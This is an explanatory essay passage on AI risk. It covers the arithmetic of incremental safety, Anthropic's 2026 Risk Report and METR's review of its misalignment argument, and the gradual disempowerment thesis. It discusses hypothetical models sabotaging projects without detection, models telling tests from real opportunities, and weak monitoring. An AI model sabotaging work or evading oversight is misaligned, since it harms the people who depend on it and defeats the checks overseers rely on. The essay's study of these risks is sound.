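Small steps don't remove the risk by themselves. Suppose it takes ten steps to reach a very powerful AI, and safety measures have a 5% chance of failing badly at each. The chance of at least one bad failure is about 40%. But if people could recover from failures in the first eight steps, the chance of a failure they couldn't recover from would be about 10%. That figure depends on the lessons of the first eight steps holding in the last two. Yudkowsky and Soares think they probably won't, in which case the risk at each of those steps could be far above 5%.

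Their argument would be weaker if researchers could repeatedly predict how much stronger models would behave, especially in situations no earlier test had covered. The predictions would have to come before the tests, since it's easy to find an explanation afterwards. The critics' hope for small steps would be less plausible if safety measures that had worked on several models suddenly failed on the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

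### Why Anthropic's models seemed safe in 2026

That report shows how a leading company uses past experience. One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also relies on its training methods, tests of the current models and monitoring.

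METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

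If a model's record is safe only because the model is weak, the record will stop being reassuring as models improve. Suppose a model has never sabotaged an important project. That gives some reason to trust a stronger version trained in the same way if the model has no tendency to sabotage, but almost none if it was too weak to succeed.

Anthropic had already become somewhat less confident. ITmedia reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. The main reason for reassurance is that AI capabilities are limited, but METR's estimate of faster progress suggests those limits may not last long.

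Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review shows that experienced outsiders couldn't rule out misalignment with the evidence they had, but it doesn't show that the models were misaligned.

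METR's explanation would be weaker if tests showed that the models could carry out serious sabotage without detection. Good alignment would then become a more plausible explanation for the absence of harm, but researchers would also need to know that the models had seen real opportunities for sabotage and hadn't taken them for tests.

### Losing influence without a failure

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think people could lose control even if no AI ever deceives or attacks them. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition also pushes organisations to use AI, because one that insists on slower human decisions may lose to one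 that doesn't.

Good habits of trust wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and might even speed it up. Suppose a city council carefully compares its own decisions with an AI's, and each year hands over a tenth of the decisions it still makes, choosing those where the AI has the best record. After seven years, people make fewer than half of the decisions, and after 20 years about 12%. Every handover may have improved the city's services. But residents who want something the AI's targets leave out now have few officials who can help them, and those officials have less practice at running the city.

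But people already delegate a great deal without losing control. Voters don't set interest rates or design bridges, but they can elect a government that changes who does. AI could also give residents more influence by explaining a budget or helping them write an objection. Altman and Pachocki say people should keep setting goals and making trade-offs, and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

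Whether that is enough depends on whether people can take decisions back from AI. A council might keep the legal right to overrule its AI but no longer have anyone who could do the work without it. A city that competes with others for business might also find that it loses too much business when it makes decisions more slowly. These are plausible ways for people to keep formal control but lose the ability to use it. However, Kulveit and colleagues are arguing about where current pressures lead, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

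It would be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment if institutions that delegate heavily to AI still changed course as readily as others when voters or customers objected. Counting how often officials overrule the AI wouldn't settle the question, just as a high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't show whether people read them. A council could learn more by taking a few kinds of decision back from the AI for a month each year and seeing whether its staff could still make them.
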